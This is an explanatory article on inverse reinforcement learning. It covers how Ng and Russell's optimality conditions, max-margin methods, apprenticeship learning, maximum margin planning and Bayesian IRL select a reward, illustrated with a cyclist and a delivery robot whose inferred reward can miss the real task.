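# How margin-maximizing reward inference chooses a reward, and why the choice can miss the task

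## Inferring a reward from behavior, and why many rewards fit (1998–2000)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring someone's goals from their behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or to each action in a situation, and searches for the behavior that collects the most reward. IRL starts with the behavior of a demonstrator, the person or agent being observed, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers have used IRL to teach a model helicopter advanced maneuvers from a human pilot's flights and to predict which roads taxi drivers will take. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of IRL, a 360-million-parameter model of travelers' route preferences that Barnes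 and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

The same behavior can be optimal under many reward functions, some of which have nothing to do with what the demonstrator wanted. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the IRL problem "inherently ill-posed". So every IRL method that returns a single reward needs a selection rule to pick one from all those that fit.

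### A commute as a decision process

Suppose a cyclist is riding to work beside a canal. Each minute she is in one of two states, on the towpath or on the road, and chooses one of two actions, heading for the towpath or heading for the road. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. Heading for the road always works, but heading for the towpath works nine times in ten, because a gate is sometimes shut and she spends the next minute on the road.

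Her policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose she always heads for the towpath. A reward function might give 1 for each minute on the towpath and 0 for each minute on the road. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one minute ahead counts for 0.9 of its full value, and a reward two minutes ahead for 0.81. The return of a policy is the total discounted reward it is expected to collect. States, actions, transition probabilities, the discount factor and the reward function together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

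In larger problems nobody wants to list a separate reward for every state, so researchers often describe states by a few measurable features and give each feature a weight. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why this is convenient. If the reward in state s is w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w the weights, then the weights come out of the sum:

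return = E[Σ γ^t w · φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w · μ

The vector μ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature, averaged over the policy's trajectories. An observer who knows μ can compute the return under any weights by multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results. If the cyclist starts on the towpath and rides indefinitely, her discounted totals are 9.1 minutes on the towpath and 0.9 on the road. With weights of 1 for the towpath and 0 for the road, her return is 9.1. If the road's weight is −2 instead, her return is 9.1 − 1.8 = 7.3.

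### Russell's question

In a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) gave the problem its name and modern form, asking what reward function an agent is maximizing, given observations of how it acts. Economists had been working on a closely related problem for longer. According to Rawat and Rust, papers from 1993 and 1994 first showed that an analyst cannot determine a person's preferences from their choices over time without further assumptions.

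One reason to infer a reward rather than simply copy the actions is scientific. We cannot directly observe what people and animals value, and a reward function is a compact hypothesis about it. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. Another reason is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng list what a driver trades off, including following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, not changing lanes too often, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They write that they can drive competently but do not believe they could put numbers on these trade-offs. In practice, engineers adjust a handwritten reward until the behavior looks right.

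For what follows, the most important reason to infer a reward instead of copying behavior is that rewards transfer better to new conditions. Copying works in situations like those demonstrated. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, notes that the copier has seen only a limited range of states, and that changes in the surroundings make this problem worse. On a highway the traffic differs every time, so replaying an expert's path doesn't work. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with the argument that rewards hold up better than policies under such changes. Even slightly different transition probabilities can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and the machine can use it to make a new plan. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

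This argument holds only for the reward that the demonstrator really has. If the towpath closes for repairs, a planner who knows the cyclist's reward can work out where to send her instead. But a planner who believes she rides there for the water will choose a different route from one who believes she rides there for the quiet, even though both beliefs explained her old commute equally well.

### The exact condition for a reward to fit

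Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) mathematically characterized all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal.

With n states, the reward function is a column R of n numbers, one for each state. For every action a, P_a is an n-by-n table whose row for state s lists the probabilities of landing in each state after taking a there. We can relabel the actions in each state so that a1 is always the demonstrator's choice. This doesn't change the problem, and it lets the single table P_a1 describe all of the demonstrator's movements. The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a column by it leaves the column unchanged.

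Let V be the column of the demonstrator's returns, one for each starting state. Every return consists of the reward here and now plus the discounted return from wherever the demonstrator lands next:

V = R + γ P_a1 V

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP_a1) V = R, and therefore

V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand the inverse as I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, with one term for the current step, one for the next step, and so on. The inverse's entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′, starting from s.

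Next, let the demonstrator deviate once, taking some other action a in state s and going back to a1 for good afterwards. The reward R(s) is the same either way, because here it attaches to the state and not to the action. Only the value of the next state can differ. A policy is optimal exactly when no such single deviation pays in any state (a longer detour that paid would have to contain a single step that paid). Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Seoul National University, reduces the comparison to P_a1 V ≥ P_a V for every other action a. Putting in the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

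(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1

The inequality must hold in every state (every row), so n states and k actions give n(k − 1) inequalities. Choosing a1 instead of a now can change how often the demonstrator visits each state in the future. Each inequality multiplies these changes by the states' rewards in R and requires that the sum not be negative.

For the cyclist, with a reward of 1 on the towpath and 0 on the road, V comes to 9.1 from the towpath and 8.1 from the road. Heading for the towpath is worth 0.9 × 9.1 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 9.0, and heading for the road is worth 8.1, so the reward passes. For an arbitrary reward the whole condition shrinks to

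0.9 × (R(towpath) − R(road)) ≥ 0

Even knowing her full policy, we can infer only that she likes a minute on the towpath at least as much as a minute on the road, not how large the difference is. Her policy fits both a reward that makes the road a minor nuisance and one that makes it a catastrophe, although the two would justify detours of different lengths to avoid it.

The feasible set contains all the rewards that satisfy the inequalities. Since every inequality is linear in R, any weighted average of two rewards in the set is also in the set. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) adds an upper and a lower limit on the rewards, which makes the set a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces.

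### Where the surplus rewards come from

R = 0 always satisfies the condition, because it makes the left side zero whatever the policy. So does any other constant reward. If every state has reward c, then V equals c/(1 − γ) in every state. Each row of P_a1 and of P_a sums to one, so both actions lead to that same value and the difference is zero. The cyclist's discounted minutes add up to ten, so a constant reward of c gives her a total of 10c however she rides. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) uses the usual name, degenerate, for such rewards, which are feasible but fail to separate the demonstrator's policy from any other. More data will not remove them. Amin and Singh point out that zero remains in the feasible set after any number of experiments, in any number of environments.

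A partial fix is to require that the demonstrator's policy be the only optimal one, which turns ≥ into a strict >. Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the 2000 paper, relays Ng and Russell's point that this rules out a reward of zero but not rewards arbitrarily close to zero. A millionth of a point for the towpath and nothing for the road would still pass. The size of the reward hardly matters for an agent that maximizes perfectly, since a tiny reward ranks its policies just as a large one does. It matters when the agent's choices carry random noise of a fixed size, which can outweigh a tiny difference in reward but not a large one.

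Sometimes only degenerate rewards fit the behavior. If a cyclist always stays where she is, whether on the towpath or the road, one inequality requires the towpath to be at least as good as the road and the other requires the reverse, so only equal rewards satisfy both. Komanduru and Honorio allow for a case in which no non-zero reward fits. Since constant rewards always fit, this must mean that only constant rewards do.

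That outcome depends on the reward being a function of the state alone. If the reward can also depend on the action, some non-constant reward always fits. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy, in every environment, is optimal under some reward function, and that a policy which never randomizes can be made the only optimal one by penalizing each action the demonstrator never takes. Such a reward is not degenerate, because it distinguishes the demonstrator from everybody else. But it only encodes the instruction to do what the demonstrator did and doesn't explain the demonstrator's purpose, so a perfect fit is weak evidence of having found the goal.

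Rescaling is a more innocent source of surplus. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant changes the optimal policies in no environment whatever. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, much as a price is the same in dollars and in cents. Anyone who finds the surplus untidy can shift and stretch every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. (A further operation, potential shaping, adds and later subtracts a value attached to each state, and it also leaves optimal behavior unchanged.)

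The remaining extra rewards fit because the evidence is limited, and these rewards favor different behavior. The derivation above assumed that the observer knows the entire policy, but usually the observer has only a few trajectories. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that optimal trajectories reveal the optimal actions only in the states they visit. Amin and Singh adapt the feasible set to this case, so that a reward fits if some choice of the missing actions makes the completed policy optimal. For example, if the cyclist's recorded rides all stay along the canal, two rewards can both fit every ride but favor opposite actions in the hills.

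Even in the visited states, features may vary together. The towpath is quiet, and it runs beside water. If every quiet minute in the data is also a waterside minute, the data constrain only the sum of the two weights, and any split between them fits equally well. More rides along the same canal would not determine the split. Rawat and Rust note that matching the demonstrator's feature expectations is enough to imitate the demonstrator but does not single out the weights.

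### The delivery robot

In an invented example of this danger, a robot must learn its job by watching a demonstrator carry parcels through an office building. The designers record two features of each route: whether the parcel arrives (1 or 0) and how many blue floor tiles the route crosses. The real task is only to deliver the parcel. The demonstrator takes route A, which delivers the parcel and happens to cross four blue tiles. Route B also delivers it but crosses none. Route C neither delivers it nor crosses any. Later, in a new building, the robot must choose between route D, which crosses six blue tiles but doesn't deliver the parcel, and route E, which delivers it and crosses one.

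If we treat each pair of numbers as the route's feature expectations, the route's return is the weights times those features. Two simple candidate rewards, one point per delivery and one point per blue tile, give the following returns.

| Route | Building | Features (delivered, blue tiles) | Return under "reward delivery" | Return under "reward blue tiles" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrator) | first | (1, 4) | 1 | 4 |
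| B | first | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| C | first | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | new | (0, 6) | 0 | 6 |
| E | new | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In the first building, no route scores higher than A under either reward, so both rewards fit. In the new building, under "reward delivery" the robot takes E and delivers the parcel, but under "reward blue tiles" it takes D, crossing six blue tiles and delivering nothing.

The feasible set contains many more rewards than these two, including some that punish delivery. Let d be the weight on delivery and b the weight on each tile. Route A does at least as well as B when b ≥ 0, and at least as well as C when d + 4b ≥ 0. Weights of d = −1 and b = 1 satisfy both conditions, and under them the demonstrator accepts a penalty for delivering the parcel for the sake of the tiles. In the new building, the robot prefers E only if d is more than five times b. If each pair of weights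 is drawn as an arrow from the origin, the feasible arrows span about 166 degrees, and those that lead to a delivery in the new building span about 11 of them, or 7 percent. This percentage depends on the arbitrary choice to count all directions equally, and it would change if tiles were measured in dozens. Still, the demonstration gives an observer no reason to favor the weights that lead to a delivery over the other feasible ones.

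Under "reward delivery", A only ties with B, because the demonstrator had two equally good ways of doing the job and took one of them, whereas under "reward blue tiles" A scores strictly higher. An observer who requires strict inequalities to rule out the zero reward will therefore also rule out "reward delivery", the correct reward, and keep "reward blue tiles".

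## Choosing the reward with the largest margin (2000–2006)

A strict inequality rules out the zero reward but still allows rewards that are almost zero. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore proposes choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the demonstrator's behavior beats its closest competitor by the largest gap, called the margin. Ng and Russell presented this as a natural heuristic, and according to The Gradient's 2018 essay *Learning from humans*, they expected other heuristics to be useful too. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) groups their method with two later ones, from 2004 and 2006, under the name max-margin. The three differ in whether they compare the demonstrator's behavior with single actions, whole policies, or paths through many different maps.

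### A linear program over single actions

In each state, the 2000 program measures how much more future return the demonstrator's action a1 brings than the best of the other actions. It then adds these gaps over all states and looks for the reward that makes the sum largest. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate it in full. In the notation of the optimality condition, with P_a(s) for the row of P_a that belongs to state s, it reads:

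maximize Σ_s min_{a ≠ a1} [P_a1(s) − P_a(s)] (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1

and −R_max ≤ R(s) ≤ R_max in every state s

The minimum is the gap between a1 and the second-best action. Parr teaches a variant that sums the gaps between a1 and all the other actions. One disastrous action can then make the sum large even when the second-best action is almost as good as a1.

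The limit R_max is necessary because doubling every reward doubles every gap, so without a limit there would be no largest sum. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the value of R_max affects only the size of the rewards, not which states receive one. The last term of the objective subtracts λ for each unit of reward, positive or negative. This penalty tends to make many rewards exactly zero, so the solution usually rewards only a few states. Adding one variable per state turns the problem into a linear program (maximizing a linear quantity under linear inequalities), which standard software solves quickly.

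For the cyclist, the gap is 0.9 × (R(towpath) − R(road)) in each of the two states, so the sum is 1.8 × (R(towpath) − R(road)). With R_max = 1 and λ = 0, the program gives the towpath a reward of 1 and the road a reward of −1. It chooses the largest difference that R_max allows, although her policy shows only which route she prefers, not how strongly she prefers it.

The penalty doesn't help here. Raising the towpath's reward by one unit, or lowering the road's, adds 1.8 to the summed gap and λ to the penalty. The rewards therefore stay at 1 and −1 for any λ below 1.8 and drop to zero in both states for any λ above it. Zhu and colleagues prove that every such problem has a threshold like this, above which the degenerate zero reward is optimal again. They recommend searching for a λ just below the threshold, which yields the simplest nonzero reward.

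### The grid and the mountain car

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a GitHub re-implementation by Shaz-5, describes the set-ups of the 2000 experiments. In a 5×5 grid, an agent travels from the lower-left square to the upper-right one, where the run ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 percent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Given the agent's policy and the transition probabilities, the re-implemented program produced a reward close to the true one. The Gradient reproduces Ng and Russell's original pictures, in which the true reward has a single rewarded state and the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ grows. A penalty on the number of rewarded states suits a grid like that because only one state is truly rewarded.

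The mountain-car task is less favorable to the penalty. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is −1 for every step until it gets there, so almost every state has a nonzero reward. Position and velocity vary continuously, so it is impossible to write one inequality per state. According to Parr, the workaround is to sample some of the states, express the reward as a weighted sum of features, and replace the hard inequalities with a penalty for violating them, in case no choice of weights makes the demonstrator optimal. The features were 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. Shaz-5 reports that the resulting reward captured the structure of the true one.

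Zhu and colleagues report more precise results for a larger, 16×16 grid with five actions and a 10 percent chance of a random move. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward, where 1 means the two are proportional and unrelated rewards score around 0. The optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the demonstrator's in 94 percent of the states. Because the constraints force the demonstrator's policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, the other 6 percent are presumably ties that the planner broke differently. Maximizing a sum of gaps allows ties because wide gaps in some states can make up for no gap in others.

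The constraints also require a demonstrator with one stable goal. In another test by Zhu and colleagues, an agent on a 48×48 grid chases a target that jumps to a new square each time the agent reaches it. No single reward explains the whole trajectory, and they expect the original program to return zero in such cases. They supplied the times of the 48 jumps to the method, cut the trajectory at those points, and solved a relaxed program for each piece, which recovered every target.

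### Comparing whole policies

When the observer has only sample trajectories, Ng and Russell's procedure keeps a list of candidate policies. Each round, it chooses the reward weights that best separate the demonstrator from the candidates, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. According to The Gradient, the loop ends after a large number of rounds. Parr calls the procedure "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step.

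Abbeel and Ng turned the loop into an algorithm with a stopping test and a guarantee. They assume that the true reward is w* · φ(s) for known features φ and unknown weights w*, and that an observer can solve the ordinary planning problem for any weights. The only information the algorithm needs from the demonstrator is an estimate of the feature expectations, μ_E, which the observer gets by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded trajectories. The algorithm then works as follows.

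1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations, μ_0.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that maximize the smallest of the gaps w · (μ_E − μ_j) over all policies j found so far. Call the result t.
3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s), add its feature expectations to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 2 chooses the reward by finding the weights w under which the demonstrator beats every earlier candidate by at least t, with t as large as possible. It limits the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which serves the same purpose as R_max. Because this limit is not linear, the step requires a quadratic program. Abbeel and Ng point out that this is the same calculation as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible strip.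 Here one group is the single point μ_E, the other is all the candidates, and w points straight across the strip.

Step 4 then finds the candidate policy that scores highest under those weights, which is the hardest test of the weights. If they were wrong in a way that affects behavior, the new policy's features will differ from the demonstrator's, and the next round will have to find weights that separate the two.

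### Why matching the features is enough

Suppose a policy has feature expectations μ within a distance ε of μ_E. For any weights w of length at most 1, the difference between the two returns is

|w · μ − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The equality holds because returns are linear in the features. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The proof doesn't depend on the true weights, so the policy comes within ε of the demonstrator's return under every linear reward with weights of length at most 1, including the true reward. If the features match exactly, the returns are equal for weights of any size.

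This is the main reply to worries about inferring a wrong reward. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward. In the first office building, a robot with the same feature expectations as route A delivers the parcel, even if it was optimizing a reward for blue tiles.

The guarantee applies only if the loop produces such a policy. When the loop stops, t ≤ ε, so no weights of length at most 1 put the demonstrator more than ε ahead of every candidate. Under the true weights, then, at least one candidate comes within ε of the demonstrator's return, but the observer doesn't know which. Abbeel and Ng let the designer inspect the candidates and pick an acceptable one. Alternatively, the robot can choose a candidate at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each run and follow it throughout. The feature expectations of this mixture are the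 average of the candidates' feature expectations, weighted by those probabilities, and some mixture lies within ε of μ_E. To see why, let μ̄ be the feature expectations of the mixture closest to μ_E, and let δ be the distance between them. The vector of length 1 that points from μ̄ toward μ_E separates the demonstrator from every candidate by at least δ. Since t is the largest possible separation, δ ≤ t ≤ ε.

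Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always stops, after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to k log k for k features. They also prove that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to secure the result with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the allowed chance of failure). With 15 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. Practice was far kinder. On grids of 128×128 squares, divided into 64 regions of which a few carried a reward, the algorithm approached the demonstrator's return after a few trajectories. Rival methods that copied actions needed many more. The grids met the assumptions perfectly, since each region had its own feature and the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of them.

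### Five ways to drive

The best-known test in the paper uses a simulated highway. The car drives at 25 meters per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can steer into one of three lanes or onto the ground on either side of the road. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds for each style, Abbeel and Ng chose a policy by inspection.

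The learned driving resembled the demonstration in every case. When the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, collisions took up 12 percent of the driving time, against 13 percent for the learned policy. There was no true reward to compare with, so the evidence consists of this resemblance and of the weights behind each policy. Six of the 15 weights for three of the styles were:

| Style demonstrated | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
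|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Abbeel and Ng note that the weights generally make intuitive sense, though their theory gives no guarantees about them. For example, collisions have a negative weight for the careful driver and a positive one for the reckless driver. The middle-lane driver never left the middle lane and so showed no preference among the other four positions, but the weights still rank them. On the lane weights alone, driving off the road on the left (−0.011) is better than driving in the left lane (−0.277) or the right lane (−0.510), so if roadworks closed the middle lane, a planner with this reward would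 leave the road.

The weights only had to separate the demonstrator from the candidates the algorithm had already tried. Presumably those candidates spent more time in the neighboring lanes than off the road, so the weights penalize those lanes more than driving off the road. This made no difference on the original highway because the middle lane was always open.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof compares two sets of feature expectations, and its inequality holds whatever environments they come from. A close match always exists in the demonstrator's own environment, because the demonstrator's policy is one of those available to the learner, but may not exist in a new environment. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) define the problem so that the demonstrations come from the same environment in which the learner will act.

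The delivery robot's new building has no route like A, which had features (1, 4). Route D has features (0, 6) and route E has (1, 1). If the robot takes E with probability p and D otherwise, its feature expectations are (p, 6 − 5p), which are closest to (1, 4) at p = 11/26, or about 0.42. The best available imitation of the demonstrator therefore loses 58 percent of the parcels. Its distance from (1, 4) is 0.59, so the guarantee still holds, but it ensures only that the return will be within 0.59 of the demonstrator's.

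The features must also include whatever the task depends on. If the designers had recorded only the blue tiles, a robot that crossed four of them and dropped the parcel would match the demonstrator exactly on that feature. Leaving out delivery is a large omission, but Abbeel and Ng show that small ones do limited harm. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by at most e in any state, each policy's return changes by at most e/(1 − γ), which adds at most 2e/(1 − γ) to the gap between the two policies.

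Finally, matching a poor demonstrator gives poor results. Syed and colleagues can sometimes do better than the demonstrator if they know the signs of the weights, for instance that collisions are bad and speed is good. They orient the features so that more is always better, require the weights to be positive and sum to 1, and look for the policy that maximizes the smallest improvement over the demonstrator on any feature. The true improvement is a weighted average of the improvements on each feature, so it is at least as large as the smallest one. Their method also returns one ordinary policy, whereas earlier algorithms returned a mixture.

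### The largest margin picks the blue tiles

The guarantee protects an imitator that stays in the first building. A designer who wants to use the inferred reward in the second building needs the reward itself to be right, and there the margin rule can be checked by hand. Let d again be the weight on delivery and b the weight on each blue tile, with d² + b² ≤ 1. Route A has features (1, 4), B has (1, 0) and C has (0, 0), so

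gap to B = 4b

gap to C = d + 4b

margin = the smaller of 4b and d + 4b

Since b cannot exceed 1, the margin cannot exceed 4. It reaches 4 only when b = 1, and the length limit then forces d = 0. The rule therefore puts all the weight on the tiles and none on delivery. In the new building, the robot takes D and delivers nothing.

The true reward, d = 1 and b = 0, has a margin of 0 because A only ties with B under it. The same happens in any task where a competing policy is also optimal under the true reward, and any reward that happens to favor the demonstrator's solution then scores higher. The rule thus penalizes the true reward for giving equal value to solutions that the demonstrator also considered equally good. Most real tasks have more than one good solution, so the problem is not limited to unusual cases.

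A different limit on the weights still doesn't give delivery enough weight. Suppose d and b can each range from −1 to 1, as with R_max. The largest margin is still 4, and every d from 0 to 1 attains it when b = 1. The robot would prefer E only if d were greater than 5b, which is 5 here. Adding a small penalty on the size of the weights, as in the 2000 program, then selects d = 0, so the preference for simple rewards removes delivery, the one feature that mattered, from the reward.

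The chosen reward depends heavily on whether B is among the competitors. Abbeel and Ng's loop compares the demonstrator only with candidates it has generated. If it starts from C, it never generates B, so the margin is d + 4b, which is largest when (d, b) points in the same direction as (1, 4). Scaled to length 1, this gives d = 0.24 and b = 0.97. Delivery now has some weight, but the robot still prefers D, by 5.8 to 1.2.

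This answer depends on the units of the features. If the designers count tiles in dozens, route A has features (1, 1/3), and the same rule gives weights of 0.95 for delivery and 0.32 for each dozen tiles. Under these weights E scores 0.98 and D only 0.16, so the robot delivers the parcel, even though nobody's behavior or purpose has changed. The robot switches to delivering once the unit exceeds about four and a half tiles. When B is included in the comparison, the choice of unit has no effect because delivery always gets zero weight.

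The algorithm meets its guarantee in both versions. A is the best route under the chosen weights, so the loop finds it at once, the margin falls to zero, and the algorithm stops with a perfect match. Testing in the first building would reveal no fault in either reward.

### Many maps, and margins that depend on the mistake

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted to learn from demonstrations on several maps and then plan on new ones. They doubted that feature matching suited this. A policy that matches the demonstrator's features is nearly as good as the demonstrator's policy for every linear reward at once, and they considered it a strong assumption that this was possible. They aimed instead to reproduce the demonstrator's paths, whether or not a true reward had generated them.

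They changed the margin in two ways. A competing path must lose by more if it is a worse mistake, and the demonstrator may fall short of the required margin at a price. For each map i, let y_i be the demonstrated path, f_i(y) the feature totals of any path y, and L_i(y) ≥ 0 the loss, a measure of how badly y departs from y_i. The method solves

minimize ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ_i β_i ζ_i^q

subject to w · f_i(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ max over all paths y of [w · f_i(y) + L_i(y)] for every map i

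The slack ζ_i is the amount by which the demonstration on map i misses its margin. C sets the penalty on slack, β_i adjusts for path length, and q is 1 or 2. Small weights now correspond to a wide margin because the loss fixes how large the gaps must be, and smaller weights make those gaps larger relative to the weights. Slack is useful when no reward makes the demonstrator both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This problem is common with imperfect demonstrations and later led researchers to replace margins with probabilities. The idea is also still used for single actions. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version of Ng and Russell's program in which each demonstrated action must beat each alternative by one unit, again with slack.

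To solve the problem, Ratliff and colleagues repeatedly plan a path on each map under the current reward plus the loss. Adding the loss raises the scores of mistaken paths, so the demonstrated path comes out on top only if its reward exceeds that of each mistaken path by at least that path's loss. If a mistaken path scores highest, the method moves the weights toward the features of the demonstrated path and away from those of the mistaken one. Each round requires only a planner, and fast planners for maps already existed.

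In one experiment, the features came from the colors of a satellite image. When the single example path followed a road, the learned reward produced paths that followed roads in an unseen part of the map, and when the example kept to the trees, the new paths did too. Another experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter, and the learned paths on unseen terrain stayed on roads and avoided buildings and grass. A classifier that predicted the demonstrator's next step was right 70 to 85 percent of the time, but its full paths matched the demonstrations poorly. These results support the idea that learned rewards transfer, at least between neighboring areas where the same colors and textures indicate the same kind of ground.

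Ratliff and colleagues also prove a bound that holds when the maps change. The learner plans a path on each new map and then sees the correct one. If some weights w* achieve the full margin on all n maps, and the features are suitably scaled, the learner's total loss is at most ‖w*‖ √(n(1 + ln n)), so its average loss per map shrinks toward zero as n grows. The learner may still fail on a map where a coincidence from earlier maps no longer holds, but the correction afterwards limits how often this can happen.

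For the delivery robot, the result depends on the loss. Ratliff and colleagues suggest a natural loss for path planning, which counts the places that a path visits and the demonstrator did not. This loss treats B as a mistake even though B delivers the parcel. If B and C each have a loss of 1 and slack is penalized heavily, the requirements are 4b ≥ 1 and d + 4b ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies them has d = 0 and b = 1/4, so delivery again gets no weight. A smaller penalty on slack only shrinks b further. If the designers know that B is acceptable and set its loss to 0, the solution has the same direction as when B was left out, (0.24, 0.97), and the robot still chooses D when it counts single tiles.

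A demonstration in the new building helps more. If the demonstrator takes E there, and D has a loss of 1, the weights must also satisfy d − 5b ≥ 1. If B still counts as a mistake, the solution is d = 2.25 and b = 0.25. The robot now takes E, but it would give up a delivery to take any route with more than nine extra blue tiles. With this demonstration and a loss of 0 for B, the shortest weight vector is d = 1 and b = 0, which is the true reward.

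Getting there required a demonstration that separated tiles from deliveries and a designer who knew that B was fine. Ratliff and colleagues let designers build such knowledge into the loss by marking certain actions as poor choices. Similarly, *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* measures its margin against a policy already known to be worse. The route the demonstrator happened to take contains neither piece of information.

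## Replacing the margin with a probability model (2007–2010)

Margin methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator's behavior has a higher return than every alternative, but real demonstrators seldom behave the same way every time. Suppose the demonstrator in the first office building makes 100 trips. He takes route A on 80, route B on 15, and route C on 5, and he fails to deliver on route C. A reward that makes all three routes optimal must give them equal returns. A and B have equal returns only if tiles are worth nothing (b = 0), and B and C only if delivery is worth nothing (d = 0), so only the zero reward makes all three optimal.

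Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum margin planning has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behavior both optimal and clearly better than any alternative. They consider this common because people make mistakes and respond to some things that a planner's model leaves out. Slack lets the margin method return an answer anyway, but that answer can ignore most of the data. If every route other than the demonstrated one counts as an equally bad mistake, the method gives delivery a weight of zero for these 100 trips, and also when the demonstrator takes B 19 times and fails only once.

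The alternative is to use a probability model in which the demonstrator is more likely to take better routes but may still take worse ones. The observer can then look for rewards that make the observed trips probable.

### A probability for every reward

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed assigning a probability to each candidate reward instead of choosing one. They give an example with four states in which at least three kinds of reward, each favoring a different state, reasonably explain the same policy.

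It starts from a prior, P(R), which states how plausible each reward function R is before anyone has watched the demonstrator. It then needs a likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if R were the true reward. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The model is

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(α Q*(s, a′))

The number α expresses confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. For the cyclist, with a reward of 1 on the towpath and 0 on the road, heading for the towpath is better by 0.81 after discounting. She therefore does so 69 percent of the time if α = 1 and 98 percent of the time if α = 5. Bayes' theorem combines the two ingredients into the posterior, the probability of each reward given the observations:

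P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × Π_i P(a_i | s_i, R)

Doubling every reward now makes mistakes rarer, but doubling α has the same effect, so the two can't be distinguished from the data. A careful demonstrator with weak preferences can behave exactly like a careless one with strong preferences.

The prior can encode outside knowledge about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have negligible rewards. For planning problems with a few goals, they suggest a prior with peaks at the low and high ends. In simulated adventure games, where neighboring states tend to have related rewards, a prior that linked neighboring states gave more accurate reward estimates than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

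The Laplacian prior connects this approach to the linear program of 2000. Its density is proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), so its logarithm subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of reward, as the λ penalty does. Ramachandran and Amir state without proof that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's program returns the most probable reward under this prior. Rawat and Rust conclude that maximizing the margin amounts to assuming that few states have a reward.

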